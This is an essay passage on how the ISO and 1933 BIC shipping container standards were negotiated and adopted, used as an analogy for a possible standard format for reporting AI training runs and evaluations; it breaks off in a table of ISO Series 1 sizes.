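# Shipping container standards as a model for reporting AI training runs and evaluations

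## What is a container standard, and what would a standard AI report be?

An intermodal container is a reusable cargo box that moves between ship, train and truck without anyone unpacking it. Most are plain steel boxes, 8 feet wide and 20 or 40 feet long, with doors at one end and a metal casting called a corner fitting at each of the eight corners. Cranes lift the box by these fittings, which also lock it to the box below on a ship or to the bed of a truck.

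A container standard is a published document that fixes the features on which this handling depends. The ones in worldwide use come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies with a secretariat in Geneva, which issued its first set between 1968 and 1970. The most important, according to BIC's *Key ISO Standards*, is ISO 668, which covers the dimensions of each type of box, the position of its corner fittings and the most it may weigh when loaded. A companion document, ISO 1161, specifies the corner fittings themselves. (BIC is the Bureau International des Containers, a private business body that set sizes for European traffic as early as 1933.)

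Researchers have proposed a comparable standard for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build AI models, and outsiders who check them, would use an agreed form to report how a model performed on tests. A fuller version would also cover how the developer trained the model. Whether the container is a good guide to such a form depends on what the two kinds of standard have in common, and they share less than the word "standard" suggests.

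### Why the box has to fit

As trade in manufactured goods grew in the 1950s, the slow, labour-intensive work of loading and unloading ships became a bottleneck. *The Standardized Container*, Egyedi's history of the ISO sizes, cites a 1967 estimate that three quarters of general cargo could travel in unit loads such as containers. Lifting a whole container by crane removes most of the piece-by-piece handling, but only if the different firms along the route all have equipment that can take it.

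In a purpose-built container ship, boxes slide into stacks between vertical guides in the hold. The legs of the port's gantry crane are a fixed distance apart, so a box that is too wide or too long causes problems during unloading. European railway engineers designed a 60-foot wagon because it can carry three 20-foot boxes, two 30-foot boxes, or one 20-foot and one 40-foot box. Road hauliers need a chassis that matches the box, and must also stay within national legal limits on width and length. A ship owner gains little from a standard box if the port has no crane for it, and the port has little reason to buy the crane until ships carrying those boxes arrive.

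The ISO standard leaves much about a container unspecified. Its drafters wanted any carrier to be able to exchange containers with any other, so they wrote what Egyedi calls a performance standard, which does not mention material. That ended an early argument between Americans who built containers in aluminium and Europeans who built them in steel. The standard dimensions also do not determine what a shipper puts inside a container.

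### Training runs, evaluations and model reports

A training run is the computation that uses data to produce a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. By early 2026, the data, labour and computing needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

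The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that the chips carry out. California regulates developers of "frontier models", and a model counts as one if its training used more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Which operations are counted therefore matters to a developer near that threshold.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, using a stated task and a scoring rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic, divides an evaluation into tasks, trials and graders. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and developers run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the logic that scores an attempt, and the score depends on what the grader checks. An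 AI agent (a model set up to use tools and act over many steps) may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader needs to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The harness is the software that runs an evaluation from end to end, putting the questions to the model, recording what happens and scoring the answers. Engineers also use "agent harness" to mean the software that lets a model use tools. The other common name for that software, "scaffold", avoids confusion. An agent's score always measures the model and its scaffold together.

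Developers publish the results in a model report, also known as a model card or system card. Bengio and colleagues describe the model card loosely, but fairly, as a document with useful information about a model, such as its purpose, training data, test performance or safety features. Its readers want different things. A regulator may need to know whether a model crosses a legal threshold, while a customer needs to choose between two products for a particular job. Auditors, meaning people or bodies outside the developer who test a model or check the developer's claims, need enough detail to repeat a test. Researchers need that too, and also want to compare models over time. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about a proposed format and found that the importance of particular fields varied with the type of reader.

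### Compatibility, measurement and disclosure

People use the word "standard" for at least three different things, and the container analogy depends on keeping them apart.

A compatibility standard lets separately made things work together. For example, the exact shape of an electric plug matters much less than whether the socket was made to the same design. Anyone who tries the wrong plug finds out immediately.

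Measurement standards, such as the metre, give people a common unit and a common way to apply it. A faulty ruler causes no immediate trouble, because the lengths it gives look plausible until somebody checks it against a better one.

Company accounts follow a disclosure standard, which specifies what a firm must reveal, under which headings and using which definitions, so that investors can compare firms. A firm can fill in every heading in the correct form and still lie about its debts, which is one reason investors want an auditor to sign the accounts.

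The standard for container sizes is mainly a compatibility standard, though not purely one, since ISO's container committee, TC 104, also covers terminology, test methods and marking. Its economic purpose is to make containers fit the equipment that handles them, and most failures to fit show up when the equipment is used.

A standard for AI reports would mainly cover measurement and disclosure. If an agent succeeds at a certain task in 75% of trials, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, a figure Anthropic uses to show how demanding consistency is. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A developer could truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98%. A measurement standard would define what each figure is called, and a disclosure standard would require the developer to publish the specified figure along with the number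 of trials. The analogy with containers is weakest in that neither standard would stop a developer from reporting a false figure.

Standard AI reports would also have some compatibility. If a reporting format (an agreed list of fields, with definitions and units) is written as a schema, software can check each record against it and load thousands of records into one database. This makes reports easier to handle but doesn't affect whether they are true.

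### Who makes a standard, and who has to follow it

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, is based on consensus, and is approved by a recognised body. Consensus here means that the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments and no important stakeholder still opposes the standard on a substantial issue, though the decision need not be unanimous.

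Standards of this sort are voluntary. ISO is a non-governmental organisation, although many of its national members are part of their countries' governments, and it cannot compel anyone to build an 8-foot box. A law, by contrast, binds everyone in its jurisdiction, and legislatures often write standards into law by citing either a particular edition or whichever edition is the latest. The standard is then compulsory in that jurisdiction but still optional elsewhere. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *What are Standards?* points out that a standard also binds those who write it into a contract.

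California's frontier-model law illustrates the difference between requiring a report and standardizing its format. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Developers may include these summaries in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill takes "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Two developers could both comply with such a law and still publish summaries that readers cannot compare.

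A design can become a standard without a committee if so many people use it that everyone else has to work with it. DOS became the standard operating system for personal computers this way, through sales. The same might have happened with containers. Before ISO took up the subject, the two American pioneers, Sea-Land and Matson, each used its own containers in a closed system, and if either firm had grown enough, ports might have had to serve its container size. A committee is slower (ISO puts its average at about three years per standard), but it gives the firms that would have lost such a contest a say in the result. AI reporting could be standardized either way. If most customers came to expect the layout of one large developer's model reports, that layout would be a standard in practice even if no one had voted on it.

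### The container as a gateway

The shipping container is what the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn call a gateway technology. In a 1988 paper, which Egyedi quotes, they defined this as a device or convention that makes "whatever technical connections between distinct production sub-systems are required" for those systems to work together within a larger one. Their example was the rotary converter, which linked the two rival forms of electricity supply, alternating and direct current. In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, David and Bunn (1991) say that the converter influenced both the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in the American power industry between 1890 and 1910. A gateway may thus favour one of the systems it connects, and a firm deciding whether to support a gateway will want to know which.

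Gateways can connect complementary systems, such as an ocean ship and the truck that meets it, or substitutes, such as a truck and a train that can each take the box inland. Because the truck and the train accept the same box, the shipper can choose between them. Egyedi also distinguishes gateways by scope. A dedicated gateway links a fixed set of systems, as the Sea-Land and Matson boxes did within their owners' networks. A generic gateway is open to systems that its designers did not anticipate, and producing one requires a standard. Egyedi argues that engineering was only part of the task, because the box also had to suit national transport rules and the commercial interests of each type of carrier.

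A reporting format for AI would be a convention, not a device. It would connect complements, namely a developer's test results, an auditor's checks and a regulator's thresholds. It would also let a customer compare two developers' reports as substitutes. A small version already exists in Every Eval Ever, which Reuel and colleagues draw on. It is a shared schema and repository with converters that take in results from several widely used test frameworks. Egyedi's wider point applies here too, since a format could work perfectly as software and still fail because it conflicts with a disclosure law or requires figures that developers regard as trade secrets.

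### Four premises

The argument from containers to AI reports rests on four premises. They need separate tests, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, even if rivals all adopted a format, its readers might learn nothing from it.

1. **Incompatible formats impose a real cost.** With cargo the cost took familiar forms, such as extra handling and equipment that could serve only one owner's boxes. With AI it falls mostly on readers. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, argue that inconsistent reporting often leaves essential questions about a model unanswered, and Reuel and colleagues make the similar complaint that readers cannot reliably compare results from different sources. A wrong choice of model, or a regulator's misplaced confidence, is harder to price than a day in port.

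2. **A non-governmental body can write a common format.** ISO did it for containers, with carriers, manufacturers and national delegations in the room. An AI body would need comparable standing with developers that compete fiercely, and it would have to describe tests that change much faster than cranes do.

3. **Rivals will adopt the format out of self-interest.** A shipping line that uses the common box gains access to other firms' ports, wagons and trucks. It is less obvious what a developer gains from making its scores easy to compare with a competitor's, particularly if the competitor's are better. The record so far is discouraging: Reuel and colleagues observe that documentation which evaluators must fill in by hand has not had wide uptake.

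4. **Adoption delivers the benefit sought.** For the container, adoption and benefit nearly coincide, because once ship, crane and truck all take the same box the cargo moves with less handling. What readers want from an AI report is knowledge of the model. A common format gives them that only if the entries are true and the underlying tests measure something they care about.

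## What did the 1933 container norms fix, and did they last?

The first international container standard is relevant to two of the four premises, that a private body can write a common format and that rivals will then adopt it. In June 1933 the BIC, then four months old, declared certain sizes and weight limits obligatory for new containers in international traffic in Europe. Some railways adopted them, but the German railway mostly built containers to other designs. After the Second World War much of Western Europe adopted a different kind of container, which the ISO container then replaced.

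### Containers before the bureau

Railways turned to containers in the 1920s because trucks were taking their small freight. A truck could carry goods door to door, while a railway had to move every crate between wagon and cart at each end unless the customer had a siding. If the customer packed the crates into a box that both vehicles could carry, the railway could offer the same service.

In the United States, B. F. Fitch began using detachable truck bodies commercially in Cincinnati in 1917, and by 1919 more than 200 served 21 railway stations. The New York Central Railroad began testing steel containers in 1921, and the Pennsylvania Railroad opened a container network from New York to Cleveland in 1928. By October 1931 a container could travel by truck to the harbour in Baltimore, cross Chesapeake Bay by ship and arrive at a rail terminal on the other side. Many historians blame regulators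 for the slow growth that followed. In spring 1931, for instance, the Interstate Commerce Commission ended a service between Chicago and Milwaukee by disallowing its flat rate per container.

Before the war, Britain's railways adopted large containers on a scale that Germany's never matched. Mielcarek, in *Przewozy kolejowe pojemników (kontenerów) w Europie Środkowej*, a history based mainly on German railway journals of the 1930s, counts about 8,000 in Britain early in that decade, holding up to five tonnes each. British customers had few private sidings, and the railways charged little to collect and deliver the containers. In Germany, some 14,000 sidings handled 70 to 75% of rail freight, so most raw materials already went from sender to recipient without a change of vehicle. The national railway, the Deutsche Reichsbahn, wanted containers for the remaining small consignments and began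 testing them in 1928.

The resulting fleets had little in common. New York Central's boxes were two to three metres long, carried four tonnes on average, and needed cranes and special wagons. The Reichsbahn preferred wheeled boxes of three cubic metres or less, which two workers could push into an ordinary covered wagon. Railways that wanted to exchange containers made their own arrangements. From 1926, Britain's Southern Railway and the French Northern Railway used four containers as a dedicated gateway for passengers' luggage between London and Paris.

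Several obstacles limited the use of containers, though their cost is hard to estimate. Many German stations and customers had no crane that could lift a five-tonne container. Until May 1935 each regional directorate of the Reichsbahn owned its containers and required their return, so even boxes of the same type did not circulate freely within Germany. At borders, carriers also had to settle customs, separate tariffs and liability for damage. A standard size would have dealt with only one of these obstacles.

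### The Venice trials and the founding of the BIC

The push for an international container came from the motor industry. At the World Motor Transport Congress in Rome in September 1928, the Italian senator Silvio Crespi proposed that road and rail use containers to work together instead of competing. The congress led to a competition for the best container in international traffic, which opened in January 1930. Its organisers included the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation in Paris, and the International Union of Railways (UIC, from its French name).

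The organisers had largely decided the size of the containers before anyone entered the competition. According to Mielcarek, the terms called for steel containers that were 2.15 metres wide and could carry five tonnes. Closed containers were to be 2.20 metres high and open ones 1.10 metres. There were 23 entrants, 12 of them German, and six models reached the jury.

The practical tests took place at Venice's maritime station, probably on 30 September 1931. Mielcarek dates the jury's meeting to September 1930, and LONSEA's *International Container Bureau*, a database entry that reproduces the League of Nations' handbooks of international organisations, gives the same month for the tests. But that entry also mentions a "1930-31 competition", and *Wheels of Industry*, in the British trade paper Commercial Motor, was still reporting the awards as news in November 1931. It says the Officine Meccaniche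 Italiane of Milan took the first prize of £200 for an open container, and five other firms, three of them German, also won money. Mielcarek records that all six models received an award, so the jury seems to have rewarded good construction without choosing a single system.

A committee continued the work through 1932, and the Chamber of Commerce founded the BIC on 22 February 1933. The handbooks in LONSEA describe three classes of member. Twelve international organisations were members by right, including the Chamber, the UIC, the League's committee on communications and transit, and federations of motor manufacturers, commercial road transport and rolling-stock builders. Active membership was open to railway companies and to associations of carriers, forwarding agents and users. Firms that made, used or traded in containers could become corresponding members.

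The membership was broad for such a narrow subject and included industries competing for the same freight. But none of the 12 organisations was specifically an association of shipping lines or ports, the businesses that would matter most to the ISO container. By 1938 the BIC had members in about 20 countries, including China and the Soviet Union but not the United States.

### What the norms fixed

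The June 1933 norms applied only to containers built after 1 July 1933 and lifted by cranes or similar gear. A container had to be either closed or open, and either heavy or light. Heavy containers could weigh up to 5 tonnes when loaded and light ones up to 2.5 tonnes, with the same 5% tolerance that railways allowed on wagonloads. A revision took effect on 1 April 1935.

| Type | Form | Length × width (m) | Height, 1933 (m) | Height, 1935 (m) | Maximum loaded weight (tonnes) |
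|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Closed | 3.25 × 2.15 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 5 |
| 42 | Closed | 2.15 × 2.15 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 5 |
| 61 | Open | 3.25 × 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.125 | 5 |
| 41 | Open | 2.15 × 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.125 | 5 |
| 32 | Closed | 2.15 × 1.50 | none | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| 22 | Closed | 2.15 × 1.05 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| 201 | Closed | 2.15 × 1.05 | 1.10 | none | 2.5 |
| 21 | Open | 2.15 × 1.05 | 1.10 | none | 2.5 |

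The competition terms, which Mielcarek takes from a Reichsbahn journal of July 1933, match the heavy types in width and in both heights, but not in length. He gives a length of 3.95 metres, so either the organisers shortened the box by 70 centimetres or somebody miscopied a digit. The five-tonne figure also changed from the weight of the load alone to the weight of the load plus the container. Mielcarek gives no dimensions for the light types or for the 1935 revision, so those figures cannot be checked in the same way.

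The usual explanation for the main size, 3.25 by 2.15 metres, is that it suited both trucks and railway wagons. A truck carried the container lengthwise, so the load was only 2.15 metres wide. A wagon could carry containers crosswise, so each took up only 2.15 metres of the wagon's length and more fitted on.

The sizes also fitted one another. Two narrow light boxes side by side with a 5-centimetre gap are as long as the square heavy box (2 × 1.05 + 0.05 = 2.15 m). Three with two such gaps are as long as the largest box (3 × 1.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.25 m). A carrier could therefore replace one big container with several small ones in the same space, whether or not the BIC planned it. ISO's committee later wanted the same property from its 10, 20, 30 and 40-foot lengths.

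The 1935 revision mainly made the closed boxes taller, after the original heights had been in force for 21 months. A Type 62 built to the new norm had an outside volume of about 17.8 cubic metres, up from 15.4, but the same five-tonne weight limit, which suggests that customers were running out of room before they reached that limit. The revision also dropped the half-height and open light types and added a closed light box 1.50 metres wide. The surviving types kept their floor sizes, so a new container still fitted in an old one's place on a truck or wagon, as long as the route had enough headroom.

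### How a private bureau could make a size "obligatory"

The Bureau International des Containers (BIC) had no legal power. The League's 1938 handbook, as reproduced by LONSEA, describes it as "an organ of investigation and liaison" and gives its income as members' subscriptions. The bureau published a bulletin and held demonstrations in Paris, Milan and Frankfurt. The BIC now says that the Chamber founded it "in an effort to educate business people", and its short history of its work leaves out the 1933 norms.

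Any force the norms had must have come from the railways, which owned the wagons and, in Germany, nearly all the containers. The Reichsbahn accepted a customer's own container only in special cases, and the design had to meet its technical standards. A railway that adopted the BIC's sizes could therefore impose them on its customers, regardless of the BIC's own authority. A body that wrote a format for AI reports would likewise depend on someone who could reject a report, such as a regulator or a large buyer of AI services.

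The English, French and Italian railways adopted large containers that met the norms the UIC recognised, according to Mielcarek, who cites an article from February 1934. Other railways were cautious.

The Reichsbahn raised practical objections with the UIC. It thought the division into heavy and light containers was too narrow to meet the needs of transport, and preferred to classify containers by volume because that was what customers cared about. It warned that if containers only had to suit cranes and forklift trucks, strict application of the rules would stop container traffic from developing, and it wanted a rule requiring wheels. It also wanted the international regulations to cover small containers, which the 2.5 and 5-tonne classes did not suit.

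German traffic developed as the Reichsbahn had argued. In May 1934 the railway issued its own construction rules for three small types, the largest of which was 1.90 metres long and held three cubic metres. It had more than 11,000 small containers that year and 16,000 by 1937, when it still could not meet demand in busy months. Customers used them for some 400 kinds of goods.

Large containers numbered about 250 in 1937, or one for every 64 small ones. (Mielcarek also gives 111 for that year, but his footnote cites a 1933 article, so that figure may be earlier.) German railwaymen called any container over about three cubic metres large, whether or not it met the BIC's norms, so the 250 is not a count of complying containers. No such count seems to exist for any country.

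The evidence for adoption is limited to three national railways that accepted the sizes, while a fourth, very large one spent most of its money elsewhere. It would be unfair to call the norms a failure on that basis, because they had only six years before the war, during a depression in which, as Mielcarek notes, railways struggled to find large consignments. The German case does show that a committee can agree on a workable container that isn't the one most customers want.

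### Rollers instead of cranes

The BIC suspended its work during the war and resumed it in 1948. In April 1951, the BIC and the Swiss transport museum's association held an exhibition of container systems at Zürich's Tiefenbrunnen station to find the best one for Western Europe. Eight countries took part, and the United States sent observers.

The UIC then standardized a system based on Dutch loading crates that had been in use since 1934. The early crates were 2.5 metres long and 2 metres wide and weighed up to three tonnes loaded. Later versions were up to 3.1 metres long and carried up to 5.5 tonnes. They had rollers underneath, and a truck driver with a winch and telescoping ramps could move one on or off without any other equipment. In German they were called Pa-Behälter, and the standard was UIC 590.

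The Pa system was close to what the Reichsbahn had asked for in 1933. It spread to different countries than the pre-war norms had: Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, Switzerland and the three Benelux countries. Britain, France and Italy, whose railways had accepted the large pre-war containers, are not on that list, although all three were represented at Zürich. The new standard kept the general scale of the old one, since a 3.25 by 2.15-metre box was still a practical size for trucks and wagons, but it no longer relied on every station having a crane. That was a large saving for a railway with thousands of small stations, though rollers and a winch did not help a port load hundreds of boxes onto one ship.

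### The end of Series 2

When ISO set up TC 104 in 1961, European representatives proposed the UIC's container as an international standard alongside the much larger American sizes. TC 104 agreed in April 1963 to include it as Series 2, over American opposition, and drafted the text in 1968. (The committee reused the name in the late 1980s for an unrelated and much bigger box.)

For a while the two series seemed to have equal standing. In March 1968 a reader asked the British trade paper Commercial Motor for the external dimensions of both, and it answered in *What are the nominal external dimensions of ISO series 1* (1968). The reply added that a third series, which the Russians were thought to favour, was under consideration for containers rated at five tons or less, whereas five tonnes had been the heavy class in 1933.

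Series 2 ended as a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. Egyedi gives two main reasons. ISO's committee correctly regarded UIC containers as equipment for traffic within a continent. The European members themselves cared more about Series 1, because the United States was Europe's most important trading partner and the savings from containers came from handling large numbers of them between continents. Railways and road hauliers expected to share in those savings. The UIC accepted the outcome and committed itself to Series 1.

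The Bureau International des Containers' *Current State of Standardisation and Future Standardisation Needs for Intermodal Loading Units* (1999) reports that Europeans objected to the American sizes, saying that their roads could not take 40-foot semi-trailers and that the average consignment in European foreign trade was far too small for such a box. They would have preferred a container of about five tonnes. In return for their agreement, they got a subcommittee on medium-sized containers, with the Soviet Union as its secretariat. The subcommittee never started work on a standard, and ISO dissolved it after some decades.

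The ISO standard of 1968 kept none of the sizes in the Paris norms of 1933. The BIC's boxes were 2.15 metres wide, while ISO's are 8 feet (2.44 metres), a width that came from American road regulation. ISO's corner fitting also came from an American design. A container that Fitch designed in the United States in 1931 was closer to the modern one than the BIC's boxes were, at 20 feet long, 8 feet wide and 8 feet high, though that doesn't mean the ISO sizes derived from it. The Paris norms and the ISO standard both came from international committees, and both fixed outside dimensions and a maximum loaded weight. But any standard for a box that several carriers handle would have to fix those things, so the similarity is little evidence that the norms influenced the standard.

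The railways withdrew the Pa containers as ISO boxes spread, and from the 1970s several European countries used the system to haul waste by truck. The BIC itself lasted, and ISO later put it in charge of registering container owners' codes. For AI reporting, the 1933 norms are good evidence that a private body can bring competing industries together and write a standard in a few months, but not that those industries will keep using it.

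## How did rivals agree on the ISO container between 1958 and 1970?

The BIC had issued its norms within four months of its founding. ISO's container committee, TC 104, started work in 1961 but did not publish its sizes until 1968, and it added a corner fitting in 1970. It built on the work of an American committee that had been meeting since 1958. By then Sea-Land and Matson were running services with containers of their own design. The two committees chose sizes that neither line used and a corner fitting adapted from Sea-Land's patented design.

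### Boxes that suited their owners

In *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, the historian Marc Levinson (2017) traces Sea-Land's container to the highway congestion that was delaying Malcom McLean's truck drivers by the early 1950s. McLean, who owned one of the largest trucking companies in the United States, thought of sending the trailers up the coast by ship. Wheels and chassis would have wasted space on board, so he decided to ship only the trailer bodies, which could also be stacked. Federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so in 1955 he sold his trucking business and bought a shipping line. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark, New Jersey, loaded 58 aluminium truck bodies onto an old tanker, the Ideal-X, which reached Houston five days later.

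The first boxes were 33 feet long. McLean later settled on 35 feet, the length of his semitrailers, according to Invention and Technology's *Evolution of a Box*. Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot boxes. The Australian ship Kooringa, which began sailing between Melbourne and Fremantle in 1964, carried boxes 16 feet 8 inches long.

In an essay for the Australian National Maritime Museum, Levinson describes differences in strength and lifting method that mattered as much as length. Some containers had internal supports to hold the weight of the boxes above, while others would be crushed at the bottom of a stack. Dockworkers lifted some by forklift slots under the floor, some by hooks through eyes on the roof, and some by fittings welded to the corners.

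Levinson thinks each of these choices was reasonable, since the companies had different customers and routes. A few also saw an advantage in being incompatible. The New York Central Railroad expected that customers who had packed its containers would be unable to send them by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. Incompatibility hurt customers, because goods packed in one shipping line's boxes had to wait for space on that line's ships and could go only to the ports it served. An AI developer may similarly benefit when its test results are hard to compare with a competitor's, and so have little reason to complain.

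### The American committee and the 40-foot box

Levinson says the US Navy prompted the first talks. In a war it would need merchant ships to supply troops abroad, and it feared that the ships and their containers would be incompatible with one another. In 1958 the American Standards Association, then the national standards body, set up a committee called MH-5 (for "Materials Handling") to choose dimensions for containers in domestic traffic. Most of the people who did the work, there and later at ISO, were engineers employed by container makers, shipping lines, railways and road hauliers. They spent years on matters such as the thickness of end walls, which was important to railways but not to shipping lines.

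The width gave them little trouble, because road regulation determined it, and in 1959 they settled on a height of 8 feet. Length was harder. Egyedi describes three proposals, each of which paired a long box with one about half its length:

- **12 and 24 feet** suited operators on the West Coast such as Matson.
- **17 and 35 feet** came from the longest trailer then legal in every state, and suited Sea-Land.
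- **20 and 40 feet** came from railway regulation, since the longest boxcar that railways could then run was 40 feet.

In 1959 several states raised their limit for road vehicles to 40 feet, and the committee dropped the pair of 17 and 35-foot lengths. Until then, 35 feet had been the longest container that a truck could carry everywhere. After the change, a haulier using a 35-foot container in one of those states left an eighth of the legal length unused. The main remaining argument for 35 feet was that Sea-Land already owned containers of that length.

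Egyedi does not say why 12 and 24 feet were rejected, but the same limit may have counted against them. A 24-foot box fills only three fifths of a 40-foot trailer, and adding a 12-foot box still leaves 4 feet empty. In 1961 MH-5 settled on boxes 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long. The American Standards Association published these sizes as MH-5.1 in 1965.

Sea-Land and Matson, which carried 70% of American container traffic that year, did not accept the result. They wanted to compete for government orders with their existing 35- and 24-foot boxes, so they pressed the Department of Commerce to recognise those lengths as well. Congress then changed the Merchant Marine Act so that the MH-5 sizes would get no preference.

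A standards committee can therefore agree on a standard that the firms with most of the traffic reject. This suggests that the largest AI developers might not be able to block a common reporting format just by opposing it. But they could still persuade legislators not to favour the format once it exists, as Sea-Land and Matson did with the ISO container.

### Width for length

In September 1960 American representatives proposed a similar programme to ISO, which set up TC 104 the following year. The committee first met in New York, and the American standards body provided its secretariat. Shipping lines, railways and makers of handling equipment sent people. One working group dealt with terms and definitions, another with dimensions, and a third with specification, testing and marking. MH-5 continued in parallel, and issues raised in TC 104 affected its work.

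Egyedi points out that TC 104's early decision to write a performance standard also kept it from favouring one region's container makers. ISO's *Specification of Corner Fittings for Series 1 Freight Containers* (1970), for example, allows manufacturers to use any material as long as the fitting passes the strength tests. Under a similar format for AI reports, developers could choose their own harness as long as they reported the evaluation's result and test conditions.

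In 1961, TC 104 surveyed the largest vehicle dimensions that each country allowed, because containers would have to stay within them. According to Egyedi, American road rules, at 40 feet long and 8 feet wide, were stricter than European ones, so in 1962 the committee accepted the American proposal for 10, 20 and 40-foot boxes. A year later it added a 30-foot box and two much smaller ones, 6 feet 8 inches and 5 feet long. The small boxes were meant to be coupled into units as long as a larger box. Three 6-foot-8-inch boxes make 20 feet, and two 5-foot boxes make 10.

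The main argument about width came in 1963. Most of Europe allowed vehicles 2.5 metres wide, and 8 feet is only 2.438 metres. The Dutch delegation proposed 2.5 metres to avoid losing the other 62 millimetres. It was not thinking of pallets, because people still filled containers by hand and hardly anyone would have given up container space to a wooden platform. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Scandinavian countries supported the Dutch.

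The United States, the Commonwealth countries (including Britain) and Japan opposed the proposal, mainly because it conflicted with their road rules. The British and Japanese also objected on principle, arguing that if they accepted 2.5 metres, someone would soon ask for 2.6. This eventually happened in the Benelux countries.

The opponents then said they would accept a width of 2.5 metres only if no container was longer than 30 feet, a length already common in Britain. The Dutch and their allies wanted the 40-foot box more than the extra width, because they expected cargo volumes to grow, so they gave in on width. They also hoped that a container in use everywhere would be cheap enough per day to make up for the lost space.

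The Europeans had good reason to take the deal. A box 40 feet long and 8 feet wide covers about 29.7 square metres, 30% more than the roughly 22.9 square metres covered by a box 30 feet long and 2.5 metres wide. The narrower width reduced the 40-foot box's floor area by 2.5%.

Egyedi's account implies that Europe's roads could already take the 40-foot box, but this may not have been true in every country. The second edition of the size standard, ISO's *Dimensions and Ratings of Freight Containers* (1970), has a note beside the 40-foot length warning that certain countries limited it by law. The European objections to 40-foot semi-trailers also suggest this. Eight feet was probably the strictest width limit among the main trading countries, but some members probably could not yet use the 40-foot length on the road.

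### Whose corner fitting?

A port cannot use a container that its cranes cannot grip, even if the container is the right size. A TC 104 working group took up corner fittings in London in 1962 and had two designs to consider, both American.

Keith Tantlinger had designed one of them for McLean in 1955. Each corner post had a socket at each end. The crane carried a spreader, a frame with a cone-shaped lock at each corner. The operator lowered the cones into the container's top sockets and turned them so that they could not pull out. Separate locks with a cone at each end fastened stacked containers together. ANSI (2011), the successor to the American Standards Association, credited this "simple but game-changing modification" with letting carriers link containers together and stack them high.

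The National Castings Company offered the other design, which was very similar to Matson's. It also had a hollow fitting at the corner, but the lugs on the spreader were made of several parts, and a wedge forced the parts apart once the lugs were inside the fitting. Tantlinger later said the company had designed its fitting to get around Sea-Land's patent.

Much of the early argument took place in an MH-5 task force that Tantlinger chaired. He had left Sea-Land and now worked for Fruehauf, a trailer manufacturer, and he also chaired the trailer makers' trade association. In a lecture in about 1982, he called the process a dog fight, driven by proprietary interests and business relationships. He was not neutral, and much of Egyedi's account of this episode comes from him.

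The task force rejected the National Castings design because it was too expensive and nobody had proved it in general use. Sea-Land's fitting worked, but a national standard could not require every container owner to use one company's patented part. Tantlinger asked Sea-Land, his former employer, to release the patent. Sea-Land had no obvious reason to help the MH-5 committee, which had refused to include its 35-foot length, but it agreed. Its letter, dated 29 January 1963, also let the committee change the dimensions of the fitting and the lock.

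The argument went on for more than two and a half years after that. The trailer makers proposed a modified version of Sea-Land's fitting, but MH-5 rejected it, so the Americans had no standard to present when TC 104 met in Hamburg in 1964. Tantlinger described the modified design anyway and handed out half-scale models so delegates could see how the lock worked. In September 1965 MH-5 adopted a version of it, and eight days later TC 104 accepted the design unanimously at The Hague. The committee decided that each container should have eight fittings and left their exact positions and tolerances to later meetings.

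Levinson's 2017 article gives a different account of the patent release. In it, shipping industry leaders treated McLean as an outsider, and he took no part in the talks. After "a decade of fruitless bargaining", the negotiators turned to him for a solution, and he let the industry use Sea-Land's patents royalty-free. A decade of bargaining from 1958 would have ended in 1968, three years after the vote at The Hague. The essay for the Australian National Maritime Museum does not date the release, but places the end of the bargaining no later than 1966.

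Egyedi's date is more reliable because it comes from a specific letter. The two accounts also differ on how much the patent mattered. Levinson writes that McLean's gift ended the deadlock, while Egyedi writes that it removed one objection to one of the designs and that the committees still had to agree on the details. Both accounts say that McLean gave up the royalties and did not argue the case in committee himself.

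McLean's motive for giving up the patents is less certain. FreightWaves reports that Ron Katims, a former Sea-Land executive, told a port industry conference that it was the most important decision ever made in container transport. Katims said McLean thought it better to let the industry grow than to keep the patents to himself. That is plausible, but Katims was recalling events from many years earlier, and he spoke of hundreds of patents, far more than the 1963 letter seems to have covered.

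Besides Sea-Land, the American company Strick gave up a patent on a related lifting mechanism in March 1966. The published standard has an appendix on the release of patents. Egyedi notes that companies have rarely been so generous in other standards processes.

### What the documents fixed

TC 104 could only propose a standard. ISO sent each draft to its national members, called member bodies, for approval, and the ISO Council then decided whether to accept the draft as an ISO Recommendation.

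The committee adopted its draft on sizes in 1964, and ISO circulated it in May 1965. ISO published it almost three years later as R 668, *Dimensions and Ratings of Freight Containers* (1968). R 668 set outside dimensions and maximum loaded weights for the American sizes, which it called Series 1, and for the smaller European Series 2.

Twenty member bodies voted for the draft and five against: Australia, France, Ireland, Poland and the Soviet Union. ISO gives no reasons for their votes. France might have opposed the draft because it had wanted the wider box in 1963. But Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden had wanted it too and still voted for the draft, so most of the members that had given up the extra width kept to the compromise.

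The revision of October 1970 lists these sizes for Series 1. All of them are 8 feet wide.

| Designation | Length | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 40 ft | 8 ft |
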